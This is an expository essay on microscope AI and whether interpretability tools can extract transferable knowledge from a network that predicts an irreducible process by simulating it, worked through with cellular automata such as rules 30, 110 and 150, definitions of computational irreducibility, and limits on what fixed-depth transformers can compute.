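# What Interpretability Can Extract from a Model That Simulates Rather Than Abstracts

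## Reading knowledge out of a model, and the argument that a simulator has none to give

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers write a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's predictions fit the data, but the procedure the network ends up following is usually opaque even to them. Most interpretability researchers want to learn about the network itself, for instance whether it will behave safely once deployed. A smaller group wants to learn about whatever the network predicts. If a network predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human theory does, its internals may contain something about proteins that biologists have not found.

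Microscope AI is the proposal to train powerful predictive models solely to inspect what they have learned, and never to deploy them to act or advise. One objection is that a model may hold no general knowledge to read if it predicts a system's behaviour by running a copy of the system step by step.

### Microscope AI

The idea reached AI safety researchers through Evan Hubinger's online essay *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (November 2019). The essay describes the opinions of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, though Hubinger warned that it was his interpretation and that Olah might put things differently. Olah replied that the account was pretty accurate, and credited the name "microscope AI" to Nick Cammarata and much of the thinking to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

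The idea grew out of a worry about agents, meaning AI systems that take actions in the world. Olah thought safety researchers had accepted too quickly that someone must build them. Agents do seem likely to outcompete the alternatives, as Olah granted, but nobody has to build one. A developer could instead train a predictive model on a large body of data and use interpretability tools to work out what it had learned. People could then draw on those findings when deciding what to do, without using the model's outputs.

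Olah used Google Translate as an example. Someone who enters a French sentence and gets an English one back is using the translation network as a tool, or what AI safety researchers call an oracle, and the value lies in the output. A microscope would be an interface that showed all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the network. Its users could learn a great deal about French and English even if they never translated a sentence.

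The proposal rests on a general claim that Hubinger quotes from an older essay by Olah: "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on." Olah compared a network to a telescope, whose user learns a little about telescopes and much more about stars. If the argument about simulators is right, Olah's claim is false for that class of models.

Some evidence supports the claim. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list several cases where researchers extracted new knowledge from a network. One group found unfamiliar chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and taught them to top grandmasters. Another trained a network on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions, and used it to show how facial features sway judgments. A third found previously unknown features of cell shape that predict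 which proteins an immune cell produces. In each case there was a regularity to find, and people could learn it. Results elsewhere are more mixed, and *From Observation to Insight* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery with AI, attributes the failures to the basic limitation that the tools interpret the model rather than the world itself.

### What the tools do

A neural network is a stack of layers, the first of which receives the input as numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the values it receives by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The results pass to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and the intermediate values are the network's activations. Because the number of layers is fixed, a forward pass takes the same amount of computation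 for an easy question as for a hard one.

A rollout means running a network repeatedly and feeding each output back in as the next input. Language models write this way, one fragment of a word per pass, and a weather network that forecasts six hours ahead can reach five days in twenty passes. A network could simulate a system by stepping through its states layer by layer within a single pass, or across the passes of a rollout. Sharkey and colleagues point out that most existing research examines the mechanisms behind a prediction at a single time step.

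The simplest inspection tool is the probe, a small model that researchers train to recover a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If a probe can recover the position of every piece from a chess network's activations, then those activations contain that information. But because probes detect correlations, this doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, has a section on this weakness and on when probing is appropriate.

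A probe also requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. To avoid this, researchers can look for features, the units of meaning that the network itself uses. According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), much evidence suggests that language models encode many features as directions in the space of activations. A network can represent more features than it has units if only a few features are active at once. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a wide auxiliary network that reconstructs the activations from a small number of active elements, and then try to work out what each element represents. The reconstruction loses information. When one team inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million elements into GPT-4, a large language model from 2023, the model's performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

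A circuit is a group of features or components, and the connections between them, that together carry out part of the computation. The best-known example comes from a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face. It used a method built from Fourier transforms, which turn the numbers into waves, rather than adding and carrying as people would. Researchers recognised the method only after reverse-engineering the network.

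Researchers can test whether such a description is right by intervening on the network. They can delete part of the activations (ablation), replace it with the corresponding part from a run on another input (patching), or push the activations along a feature's direction (steering), and then check whether the output changes as the description predicts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a mechanistic explanation as one that names the variables inside the network that produce a behaviour and traces how one affects the next. The explanation must also point to particular places in the network, break down into parts that fit together, predict what the network does with new inputs, and be testable by intervention. The definition does not require the explanation to be any shorter than the computation it explains, so a complete account of a simulator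 could satisfy it while giving the reader only a way to run the simulation again.

### A world small enough to work by hand

Elementary cellular automata make good test cases because the rules of their "world" are completely known. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced them in 1983. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each white (0) or black (1), that changes in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, so a transition rule, which turns one state of the system into the next, is a table with eight entries. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in such a table, and hence 256 automata (MathWorld, *Elementary Cellular Automaton*).

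This is the table for rule 30:

| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next colour of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The number comes from the bottom line, since 00011110 is 30 in binary. Under this rule, a cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black.

The starting row is endless and white except for one black cell. The white cell just left of the black one has the pattern 001, so it turns black. The black cell has 010 and stays black. The white cell just right of it has 100 and turns black. Every other cell has 000 and stays white, so the first new row is 111. For the second new row, the five cells that could change have the patterns 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the table gives 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. For the third, the seven patterns 001, 011, 110,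 100, 001, 010 and 100 give 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

```
step 0    0 0 0 1 0 0 0
step 1    0 0 1 1 1 0 0
step 2    0 1 1 0 0 1 0
step 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

MathWorld's *Rule 30* has the same rows, and continues the centre column (1, 1, 0, 1 so far) with 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. No one has found a pattern in that column. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that it does not start repeating within the first billion steps. Finding the colour of the centre cell at step *n* by running the rule takes on the order of *n*² cell updates, or about a million for a thousand steps. Wolfram offered prizes for three questions, one of which is whether a much shorter computation exists, and the algebraic results in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) leave that question open.

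### Two ways to predict a falling stone

Two predictors calculate the height of a stone four seconds after it is dropped from a 100-metre tower, ignoring air resistance. One uses the formula for the distance fallen, ½ × 9.8 × *t*², which gives 78.4 metres, so the stone is at 21.6 metres. The other has no such formula. It stores a height and a speed, and for every hundredth of a second it lowers the height by the speed times 0.01, then raises the speed by 9.8 times 0.01. After 400 rounds it arrives at 21.8 metres, and smaller time steps would bring it closer to the formula's answer.

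The stepping predictor simulates, meaning that it computes the successive states of the system at or near the system's own level of detail. This leaves a trace, the full record of the intermediate states. The formula predictor abstracts, meaning that it predicts from a summary that discards most of the detail, so it never represents where the stone was at two seconds. For a fall of forty seconds, the simulator needs ten times as many rounds, while the formula needs the same few multiplications as before.

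The formula predictor and the simulator produce nearly identical outputs, so only inspecting their internals would distinguish them. The formula predictor squares the time, which shows a reader that doubling the time quadruples the distance, for this stone and for any other. The simulator contains an update rule and a list of 400 heights, with no squared term in either.

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, quotes a group of ecologists on astronomical models that give the Earth's position millions of years ahead without computing the motions in between. The ecologists think such skipping is often impossible for ecosystems. Some cellular automata do allow it. Rule 254 turns a cell black whenever the cell or either of its neighbors is black. Starting from one black cell, it produces a solid block 2*n* + 1 cells wide after *n* steps, so anyone who has noticed this pattern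 can predict step one million without running the rule. Rule 254's table is the same size as rule 30's, so a rule's length does not determine whether its behavior can be summarized.

Simulation and abstraction are both relative to a level of detail. The stepping predictor simulates the stone as a single point with a height and a speed, but that point is itself a drastic summary of the stone's atoms. For a cellular automaton, the level is clear because there is nothing below the cells.

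Real models can also combine simulation and abstraction. The pattern that rule 30 grows from one black cell is fairly regular on its left side, where the diagonals repeat, and disordered elsewhere. Wolfram measured the border between the two regions over the first 100,000 steps and found that it drifts left by about a quarter of a cell per step. An efficient predictor could use the repetition on the left of the border and compute cell by cell on the right. A network trained on weather or proteins might likewise abstract some parts of its subject and simulate others, and then there is no single answer to whether the whole network simulates.

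### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against reading knowledge out of a simulator can take the form of numbered steps.

1. The domain has no shortcut: it is computationally irreducible, so no method computes its later states substantially faster than running it step by step.
2. The model predicts the domain well.
3. So the model simulates the domain.
4. A simulation holds no summary of what it simulates. It holds a transition rule and the states that the rule produces.
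5. So inspecting the model yields no transferable insight, meaning knowledge that lets a person, or another system, predict or understand new cases with much less work than running the model.

Rule 30 makes the argument intuitive. Suppose a network takes any starting row and returns, without error, the colour of the centre cell a thousand steps later. Its builders inspect it and find the eight-entry table they already had, applied about a million times. They can explain why a particular row produces a black cell by giving the trace, but for a different row they have to produce another trace from scratch.

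The closest published argument comes from Wolfram, who coined the term computational irreducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he holds that nothing, including AI, can avoid simulating the steps of an irreducible process, and that reducibility is what makes compressed summaries and human understanding possible. Together, these claims come close to steps 3 and 4, though Wolfram does not apply them to inspecting a trained predictor. He also holds that every irreducible process contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that can be predicted with little computation, and a defender of microscope AI will want to know whether a model's internals reveal them.

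The argument from simulation is easy to confuse with two others, which imply that networks are hard to read. *The limited upside of interpretability* treats the AI system in its surroundings as irreducible, and raises the concern that no study of its internals will forecast what it does. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram suggests that training tends to settle on some wild computation that happens to give the right results, so we shouldn't expect a general narrative explanation of how a network works. The argument from simulation grants that the network may be perfectly legible, but concludes that the reader would still learn nothing new.

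Its steps are different kinds of claims, and they can fail separately. Step 1 is a claim about the domain alone. Philosophers have often taken it to mean that the process can be predicted only by simulating it, but Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) disputes this reading in *Setting the Demons Loose*. The section "When a process has no shortcut" covers exactly what irreducibility means and who has proved it of which processes.

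A network may fail to meet step 2. Wolfram trained one with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton 64 cells wide. Given the top half of each pattern, the network had to produce the bottom half. It got the simple stretches basically right and the complicated ones only vaguely right. Vaguely right output does not establish that a network is simulating anything. "How a neural network simulates, and how to tell" therefore tests steps 2 and 3 together by examining whether networks can carry out such a computation exactly and what evidence would reveal it.

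The inference to step 3 also assumes that a model must use either a shortcut or a full simulation. The amount of computation available may determine which method training favours, and a model with too little may learn a rough summary instead. "How computing power decides between simulating and abstracting" discusses that possibility.

Step 4 is a claim about what a model contains, and the section "What a simulating model does contain: rule, state and method" checks it against networks whose internals researchers have examined. The builders in the rule 30 example knew the rule table beforehand, but people modeling a protein or a storm might not know the equivalent rules.

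The inference from "no summary" to "no insight" in step 5 remains. A simulated world can have regularities that the simulator does not represent, just as the stepping predictor has no square in it. "Patterns in the simulated world that the model does not represent" discusses whether the model can still help someone find them. A person may also want much less than a general law, such as the reason this row ended in black, and "Explaining a single prediction made by simulation" covers that case. "What this means for microscope AI" covers the consequences for Olah's proposal, including his conjecture about how legible models stay as they grow more capable.

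## When a process has no shortcut

Step 1 of the argument depends on irreducibility, an idea that Wolfram first discussed in the early 1980s. A system is irreducible if no method can predict it with much less work than the system's own evolution takes. Wolfram writes that scientists had tended to assume that anyone with the right model of a system could find such a method. A formula does predict the motion of two bodies orbiting each other, so nobody has to trace the orbit. Nobody has found such a formula for three bodies, and Wolfram suspects that this system and many others are irreducible.

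The argument requires irreducibility to imply both that no quicker method exists and that any successful predictor must simulate the process. These are different properties, and a definition of irreducibility that guarantees one may not guarantee the other.

### The cost of a thousand rows

An elementary cellular automaton that starts from one black cell (row 0) can have changed at most 2*n* + 1 cells by row *n*. Simulating it to row 1,000 therefore means updating 3 + 5 + 7 + … + 2,001 = 1,002,000 cells. That figure is much the same for every rule whose pattern spreads in both directions, but the rules differ in whether row 1,000 can be found without simulating the rows before it.

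Rule 158 turns a cell black for the patterns 111, 100, 011, 010 and 001, and white for the other three. Its first rows are:

```
row 0            1
row 1           111
row 2          11101
row 3         1110011
row 4        111011101
row 5       11100110011
```

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) points out that an even row *n* is the block 1110 repeated *n*/2 times, with a 1 at the end, and an odd row is 111 followed by copies of 0011. The pattern continues indefinitely because the rule turns a long run of 1110 into a run of 1100, and turns that into a run of 1011, which is the original run shifted along. So row 1,000 consists of 500 copies of 1110 and a final 1. Writing it down takes about 2,000 steps, one five-hundredth of the number needed to simulate it. For row one million, writing it down takes half a million times fewer steps than simulating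 it. Finding a single cell of row 1,000 takes even fewer steps, because the cell is white (0) if its position, counted from the left, is a multiple of four.

Rule 150 also has a shortcut, although it is a close relative of rule 30. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the values, 0 or 1, of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour, rule 30 makes the next cell black when *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* is odd. Rule 150 omits the product *qr*. Wolfram gives a formula for the column beside its centre. Counting the starting row as row 1, the cell is black if the row number in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. The number 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary, which ends in three zeros, so the cell in that row is black. The formula requires checking ten digits instead of making a million cell updates.

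Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30. Zwirn and Delahaye classify the elementary automata by how much computation it takes to simulate them and how much it takes to calculate the result directly. For rules 30 and 110, they leave the second amount as a question mark. (Their table prints 90 where the text discusses 30.) Wolfram's third prize question is whether finding the *n*th cell of rule 30's centre column takes at least on the order of *n* steps. This is a lenient threshold, since simulation takes about *n*² updates. Wolfram expects that somebody could get below *n*² by exploiting the limited variety of patches in the pattern. A definition of irreducibility therefore has to specify how much faster than simulation a method must be to count as a shortcut.

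### Chaos is a different obstacle

People often attribute nature's unpredictability to chaos, in which tiny differences between starting states grow until forecasts fail. The logistic map, a standard example, repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with 4*x*(1 − *x*). An error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so a starting value known to one part in a million is useless for prediction after about twenty steps.

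Yet this map has a shortcut. If the starting value is the squared sine of some angle, then the value after *n* steps is the squared sine of 2ⁿ times that angle. The formula skips the steps in between, but it is as sensitive to an error in the starting angle as the step-by-step calculation.

Rule 30 started from one black cell has the opposite problem. Its starting state is known perfectly because there is nothing to measure, so simulation always gives the right answer, but we lack a way to get that answer with less computation. In a chaotic system, every method, including simulation, fails once the error has grown large enough. Zwirn and Delahaye distinguish the two obstacles, but they list the logistic map as a candidate for irreducibility when the computer keeps only a limited number of digits. Rounding at every step turns the map into a different process, which the sine formula no longer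 describes exactly.

A real system can be both chaotic and irreducible. But chaos doesn't support step 1 of the argument from simulation, and it undermines step 2, because no model can predict a chaotic domain far ahead, however the model works internally.

### Making the idea exact

Zwirn and Delahaye reject the simplest definition of irreducibility as too strict. Under that definition, a process is irreducible only if every way to reach its *n*th state passes through all the earlier ones. A program could run rule 30 with black and white exchanged throughout (this is rule 135) and swap the colours back at the end. It would never produce any of rule 30's intermediate rows, but nobody would call it a shortcut, so a good definition has to count it as a simulation.

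The definition also has to specify what a step is. Zwirn and Delahaye use Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape one at a time. The number of steps depends on the machine's design. With their encoding, a one-tape machine needs on the order of *n*³ steps to simulate *n* rows, and a two-tape machine needs on the order of *n*². Redesigning a machine can also speed it up by any constant factor, apart from the time it takes to read the input. Running twice as fast therefore can't count as a shortcut, and the comparison has to be between rates of growth as *n* increases. It also has to be between programs that handle every *n*, because the fastest program for any single row is one that already contains the row and prints it.

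The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, doesn't tell us whether an automaton is irreducible, because a program's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to run. Suppose we called an automaton irreducible if describing row *n* took at least as much information as describing the number *n*. Rule 254 would pass this test, because its row *n* is a solid block of 2*n* + 1 black cells and specifying the block also specifies *n*, yet Rule 254 is about as predictable as an automaton can be. Rule 30's rows also have short descriptions, consisting of the eight-entry table and the row number.

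Charles Bennett's logical depth, roughly the time the shortest program takes to produce the string, comes closer. But each row has its own shortest program, while irreducibility is about whether one program can produce all the rows quickly. Logical depth also fails for yes-or-no answers. The centre cell of row 1,000 is either 0 or 1, and a trivial program can print either one immediately. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that irreducibility is a property of how the states follow one another, so no measure of an individual state can capture it.

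They also consider a definition based on speed alone, under which an automaton is irreducible if every program that computes all its rows takes at least on the order of *n*² steps. This rules out shortcuts, but a program might take just as long using a completely different method, so a successful predictor would not have to simulate the automaton.

The final definition adds a condition on how a machine computes row *n*. To simulate the process, a machine must write out every row in order, from row 1 to row *n*. A machine approximates a simulation if it writes out a series of intermediate results, in order, and some fixed program can quickly translate each result into the corresponding row. The process is irreducible if every machine that correctly computes all its rows approximates a simulation.

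In the 2011 paper, the translation had to take negligible time compared with the average time needed to simulate one row. For most automata, that average is on the order of *n* steps, and writing out a row takes as long. Zwirn (2013) therefore relaxed the condition in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, allowing the translation to take time proportional to one *n*th of what the fastest possible program needs for row *n*. If rule 30 has no shortcut, its negative qualifies under the relaxed condition, because exchanging the colours of 2*n* + 1 cells takes about as long as computing them.

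Zwirn and Delahaye use this definition to prove that no program can compute an irreducible process faster than the fastest simulation, except by a constant factor. Suppose some program were faster by more than a constant factor. By the definition, it writes out intermediate results that the translator can convert into rows. We can pause the program after each result to run the translator and write down the row. The modified program then lists every row in order, so it is a simulation. The *n* translations together add at most a constant multiple of the original running time, so this simulation would be faster than the fastest simulation, which is impossible.

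Zwirn's revision assumes that a fastest program exists, which is false for some artificially constructed functions. It also distinguishes strong irreducibility, which holds for every *n*, from a weaker kind that holds for infinitely many *n*. For example, inserting a 1 after each value of a strongly irreducible function gives a new function that is still irreducible in the weaker sense, although half of its values are trivial to predict.

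Step 3 of the argument follows almost directly from this definition. If a domain is strongly irreducible and a model always predicts it correctly, the model's computation must pass through something that can be quickly translated into the domain's own states. But the definition only requires that a translator exist, and Zwirn says explicitly that nobody needs to be able to build it. A network could therefore be simulating the domain in an encoding that no interpretability researcher knows how to read.

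But this stricter definition makes step 1 very hard to establish. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, acknowledges that nobody has proved any function irreducible in this sense. The 2011 paper lists candidates, including powers of 2 written in decimal, factorials, the *n*th prime number, rule 30 and rule 110. Some of these already looked weaker in 2013, when Zwirn noted that a program computing powers of 3 can skip many intermediate powers. Repeated squaring gets to 3¹⁰⁰⁰ in 14 multiplications instead of 999. A program can likewise skip intermediate factorials, because the numbers in a factorial can be multiplied in any order. A defender of the argument could go back to the definition based on speed, which is easier for a domain to satisfy, but would then need another reason to believe that the model simulates.

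### What mathematicians have proved about rules 110 and 30

Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal: given the right starting row, it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, provides a compiler that converts a Turing machine and its tape into a central pattern with repeating patterns on either side. The proof uses cyclic tag systems, which repeatedly delete the first symbol of a string and, depending on that symbol, append a word from a fixed list. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) checks the construction against a formal definition of universality and adds details Cook left out about how to decode the result and how long to wait for it.

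Because rule 110 is universal, some questions about it are undecidable, which means no program answers them correctly for every starting row. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives the example of whether a certain kind of glider, a pattern that travels through the automaton at constant speed, will ever appear. But the colour of a particular cell in row 1,000 is decidable, since anyone can find it by running the rule for a thousand rows. Undecidability concerns what happens eventually and doesn't measure how much computation it takes to predict a given row.

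*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) argues that an undecidable question implies at least one irreducible starting state. It is hard to see how this could follow, because only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. For any single starting state, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers irreducibility from universality, arguing that because rule 110 is universal, computing a cell in row *N* requires simulating every step. This doesn't follow either. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes an automaton designed to simulate a Turing machine slowly, taking *n*ᵏ steps to do what the machine does in *n*. If the machine is universal, so is the automaton. With *k* = 2, a million steps of the automaton carry out a thousand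 steps of the machine, and anyone who knows the construction can run the machine instead.

Universality does exclude the most extreme shortcuts. Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by much more than the square of a logarithm. Such a machine imitates all the others with little extra time, so speeding it up would speed them all up, but some computations provably need the time they take. Rule 110 imitates Turing machines less efficiently. Researchers at first thought it needed exponential time, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that polynomial time is enough, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the Turing machine's own running time. A shortcut that worked from every starting row and saved more than this overhead would contradict the same theorem, but a smaller one would not. Universality also means only that suitable starting rows exist and,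 as Wolfram notes, implies nothing about any particular row.

Neary and Woods also proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and a problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. With one processor per cell, a thousand rows of rule 110 take a thousand rounds, because each row is computed from the one before. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes the standard for a parallel shortcut as time bounded by a power of log *n* on a polynomial number of processors. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, so a shortcut might take 10², or a hundred, rounds. If rule 110 had a shortcut like this for all starting rows, so would every problem in P.

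Most computer scientists doubt that, but nobody has proved it false. Parallel shortcuts can also take decades to find. In June 2026, five researchers found a parallel method for the problem Aaronson discusses, which is pairing off two groups of people who have listed acceptable partners. The question had been open since the 1980s. Nobody had shown that problem to be P-complete, so the result doesn't affect rule 110. P-completeness matters for neural networks because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and each layer is one parallel round, as the next section explains. But it doesn't establish irreducibility, because it limits how far the number of rounds can be reduced, not the total work, and the deliberately slow automaton is P-complete too.

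Much less has been proved about rule 30. Nobody has proved it universal, and Wolfram doubts that Cook's approach would work, because rule 30 has no obvious structures from which to build a computer. Most of the existing theorems concern repetition. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns can both become periodic when the rule starts from one black cell. Her proof runs the rule sideways. Two adjacent columns determine everything to their left, so if both repeated, the whole left side would too. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the centre column can't stay a single colour forever if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. This result doesn't rule out the column becoming periodic.

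A machine with four states could output the colour given by the rule 150 formula by reading the binary digits of the row number from right to left. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* shows that a machine that did the same for rule 30's centre column would need at least 8,191 states. This rules out a shortcut that uses a small machine of this simple kind, but it does not rule out any other kind of algorithm.

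The case that rule 30 is irreducible therefore rests mainly on decades of failure to find a shortcut. Computer scientists had similar evidence that the textbook methods were essentially optimal for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old draft whose first reason for believing this is that lots of people had tried to beat those methods. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) has since refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that the AI model Claude discovered, lowering the exponents of the running times from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. An equally small improvement in computing rule 30's rows would make the rule reducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, but it wouldn't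 help anyone hoping for insight, since at a billion rows it would save less than 2% of the work, ignoring constant factors.

### Predicting well without predicting perfectly

An irreducible process may still be possible to predict well. Tabatabaei Ghomi examines the main interpretations of irreducibility and argues that, under each, it rules out only prediction that must work in all cases, over unlimited time, or with full precision.

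In the reading closest to Wolfram's own writings, irreducibility comes from undecidability. Undecidability rules out a single algorithm that is right about every input, but not a collection of algorithms that are each right about a large share of inputs. Another reading equates irreducibility with NP-hardness, as in finding the shortest tour of a hundred towns. Exact solutions to such problems can take impractically long to find, but good approximate ones are often quick. This reading fits cellular automata poorly, since running one forward for *n* steps takes only about *n*² updates. The search problem is running one backwards to find a starting row that leads to a given result.

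The definition in terms of running time has a different gap, which Tabatabaei Ghomi illustrates with bacteria that divide once per generation. Algorithm A counts them by adding one for each division, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for *n* generations. Another algorithm doubles the total once per generation but wastes a lot of time on each doubling. Its running time grows only in proportion to *n*, so it is far faster in the long run, yet algorithm A finishes first until about the tenth generation. Theorems about growth rates describe what happens as *n* goes to infinity, so they don't rule out one program getting ahead of another for the first ten steps, or the first thousand.

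Some automata that look irreducible become predictable at lower precision, when neighbouring cells are merged into blocks, a result covered in "Patterns in the simulated world that the model does not represent". Scientists rarely ask for full precision. Weather forecasters, for example, use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened each day, then averages the totals over the days. For a choice between rain and no rain, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. A forecaster who is right six days out of ten scores 0.48 if they always claim 60% confidence, and 0.66 if they always claim 90%. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that prediction comes in degrees, and that irreducibility concerns only the highest degree.

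The imaginary network that predicts rule 30 accepts any starting row and never makes a mistake, but it predicts at most a thousand steps ahead. Strictly speaking, the theorem about irreducible processes implies nothing about any fixed number of steps, and a network could in principle store all the answers. But the centre cell of row 1,000 depends on 2,001 cells of the starting row, which can be coloured in 2²⁰⁰¹ ways, and no physical table has room for that many entries. An unknown shortcut might exist, but without one, simulation is still the best explanation of how such a network could work.

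Allowing mistakes doesn't obviously make rule 30 easier to predict. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if each cell of the starting row is black or white with equal probability, then every later cell is black exactly half the time. A forecaster who ignored the starting row could therefore do no better than a Brier score of 0.5, the same as always saying 50%. The theorem doesn't apply to the pattern grown from a single black cell. For that pattern, Wolfram has run many statistical tests on the centre column without finding a significant deviation from randomness, and his attempts to train a neural network to compute the column failed. Rule 30 may take about as much computation to predict badly as to predict perfectly, though irreducibility alone doesn't guarantee this.

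Models of proteins or the weather meet none of the maximal standards, because people judge them by graded scores, over limited periods, and on cases that resemble the training data. Irreducibility doesn't rule out approximations that take little compute, and such a model could use one to predict an irreducible domain well. Step 3 therefore doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. It could still be true, because an approximate predictor may be a rough simulator, like the one that put the falling stone at 21.8 metres instead of 21.6. Finding out which kind of predictor a network is requires evidence about the network itself.

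## How a neural network simulates, and how to tell

A network could simulate an automaton by carrying out one step in each layer. Transformers, the design behind most language models, suit this well. A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each position in its input. A position may be a word fragment, a chessboard square or an automaton cell. Each layer first moves information between positions, which is called attention, and then applies the same small network at every position. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) proves that one such layer can carry out any rule in which a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Attention brings in the neighbours' colours, and the small network computes the cell's next colour.

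For rule 30, the small network needs only four units. Let *p*, *q* and *r* again be the values of the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour, and let each unit output its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The units compute *p* − *q* − *r*, *q* − *p* − *r*, *r* − *p* − *q* and *q* + *r* − *p* − 1. These totals equal 1 for the patterns 100, 010, 001 and 011 respectively, which are the four that turn a cell black, and each is zero or negative for every other pattern. The sum of the four outputs is therefore the cell's next colour. A stack of 1,000 such layers computes row 1,000 exactly, and its activations contain every row in between.

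### How many steps fit in one forward pass

A network's depth is fixed when its designers build it, but there is no limit to how many steps ahead someone might want to predict. Complexity theorists study this mismatch using threshold circuits, which are built from gates that each output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates from input to output. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that such circuits can reproduce any transformer whose numbers have a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The circuit's depth is 3 plus a fixed multiple of the number of layers, however long the input is. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that these transformers therefore cannot solve any problem that constant-depth threshold circuits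 cannot solve, however they are trained. Predicting rule 110 is probably such a problem. It is P-complete, so a constant-depth method would be an even faster parallel shortcut than the kind most computer scientists already doubt exists.

The theorem is about growth, so it doesn't rule out a network with 100 layers covering 1,000 steps. A wide layer can take several steps at once. After *k* steps, a cell's colour depends on 2*k* + 1 cells of the earlier row, so a layer can look it up in a table with 2²ᵏ⁺¹ entries, using one unit per entry. Taking ten steps of rule 30 per layer requires 2²¹ entries, or about two million. Taking twenty requires about two trillion. Extra width therefore lets each layer take a few steps, but beyond that a longer simulation needs more layers or more passes.

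A network usually has to spread a long simulation across the passes of a rollout. A language model can do something similar by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. In both cases the network applies the rule internally, but the successive states appear in its output, where anyone can read them without interpretability tools. Only the short run of steps within each pass is then an "internal simulation". The imaginary network from the argument, which returns in one pass the state of the centre cell a thousand steps later, would have to be about a thousand layers deep or enormously wide, unless rule 30 has a shortcut.

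Recurrent networks are an exception. They run the same layers repeatedly and carry activations, not just outputs, from one round to the next, so a long trace can stay hidden inside them.

### Networks trained on automata

Training may not produce a stack of rule-applying layers, even though a network could contain one. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained small transformers on rows of 20 cells. Each cell's next colour depended on its own colour and those of its two neighbours on each side, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. Burtsev gave a four-layer model ten consecutive rows produced by a random rule to continue, and tested it only on rules absent from its training data. The model coloured 96% of the cells in the next row correctly. Accuracy fell to 80% when it had to skip a row and predict the one after, and below 75% when it had to skip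 two or three.

Failure to work out the rule does not fully explain the drop, because a version that received the rule as input was almost perfect one and two steps ahead but only about 75% accurate at three and four. A lack of places to store the intermediate rows does not explain it either, because a version trained to output the next four rows together had a position for every cell of every row and still did badly on the last two. Adding layers helped. The model needed 2 layers to predict one step ahead, 4 for two, 7 for three and 10 for four. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about 2,700 layers. All the versions were also more accurate when they predicted one row at a time and used each prediction as the next input.

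One would expect this if the layers were applying the rule in sequence, although Burtsev did not look for the intermediate rows in the activations. Gray's results suggest why a step might take two layers when theory requires only one. Gray's two-layer transformers were trained on rule 150, in which a cell turns black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black. After the first layer, probes could partly recover the colours of a cell's neighbours, but not the result of the rule. After the second layer, they recovered the result with 98.4% accuracy. The first layer seems to have gathered the inputs for the second to combine.

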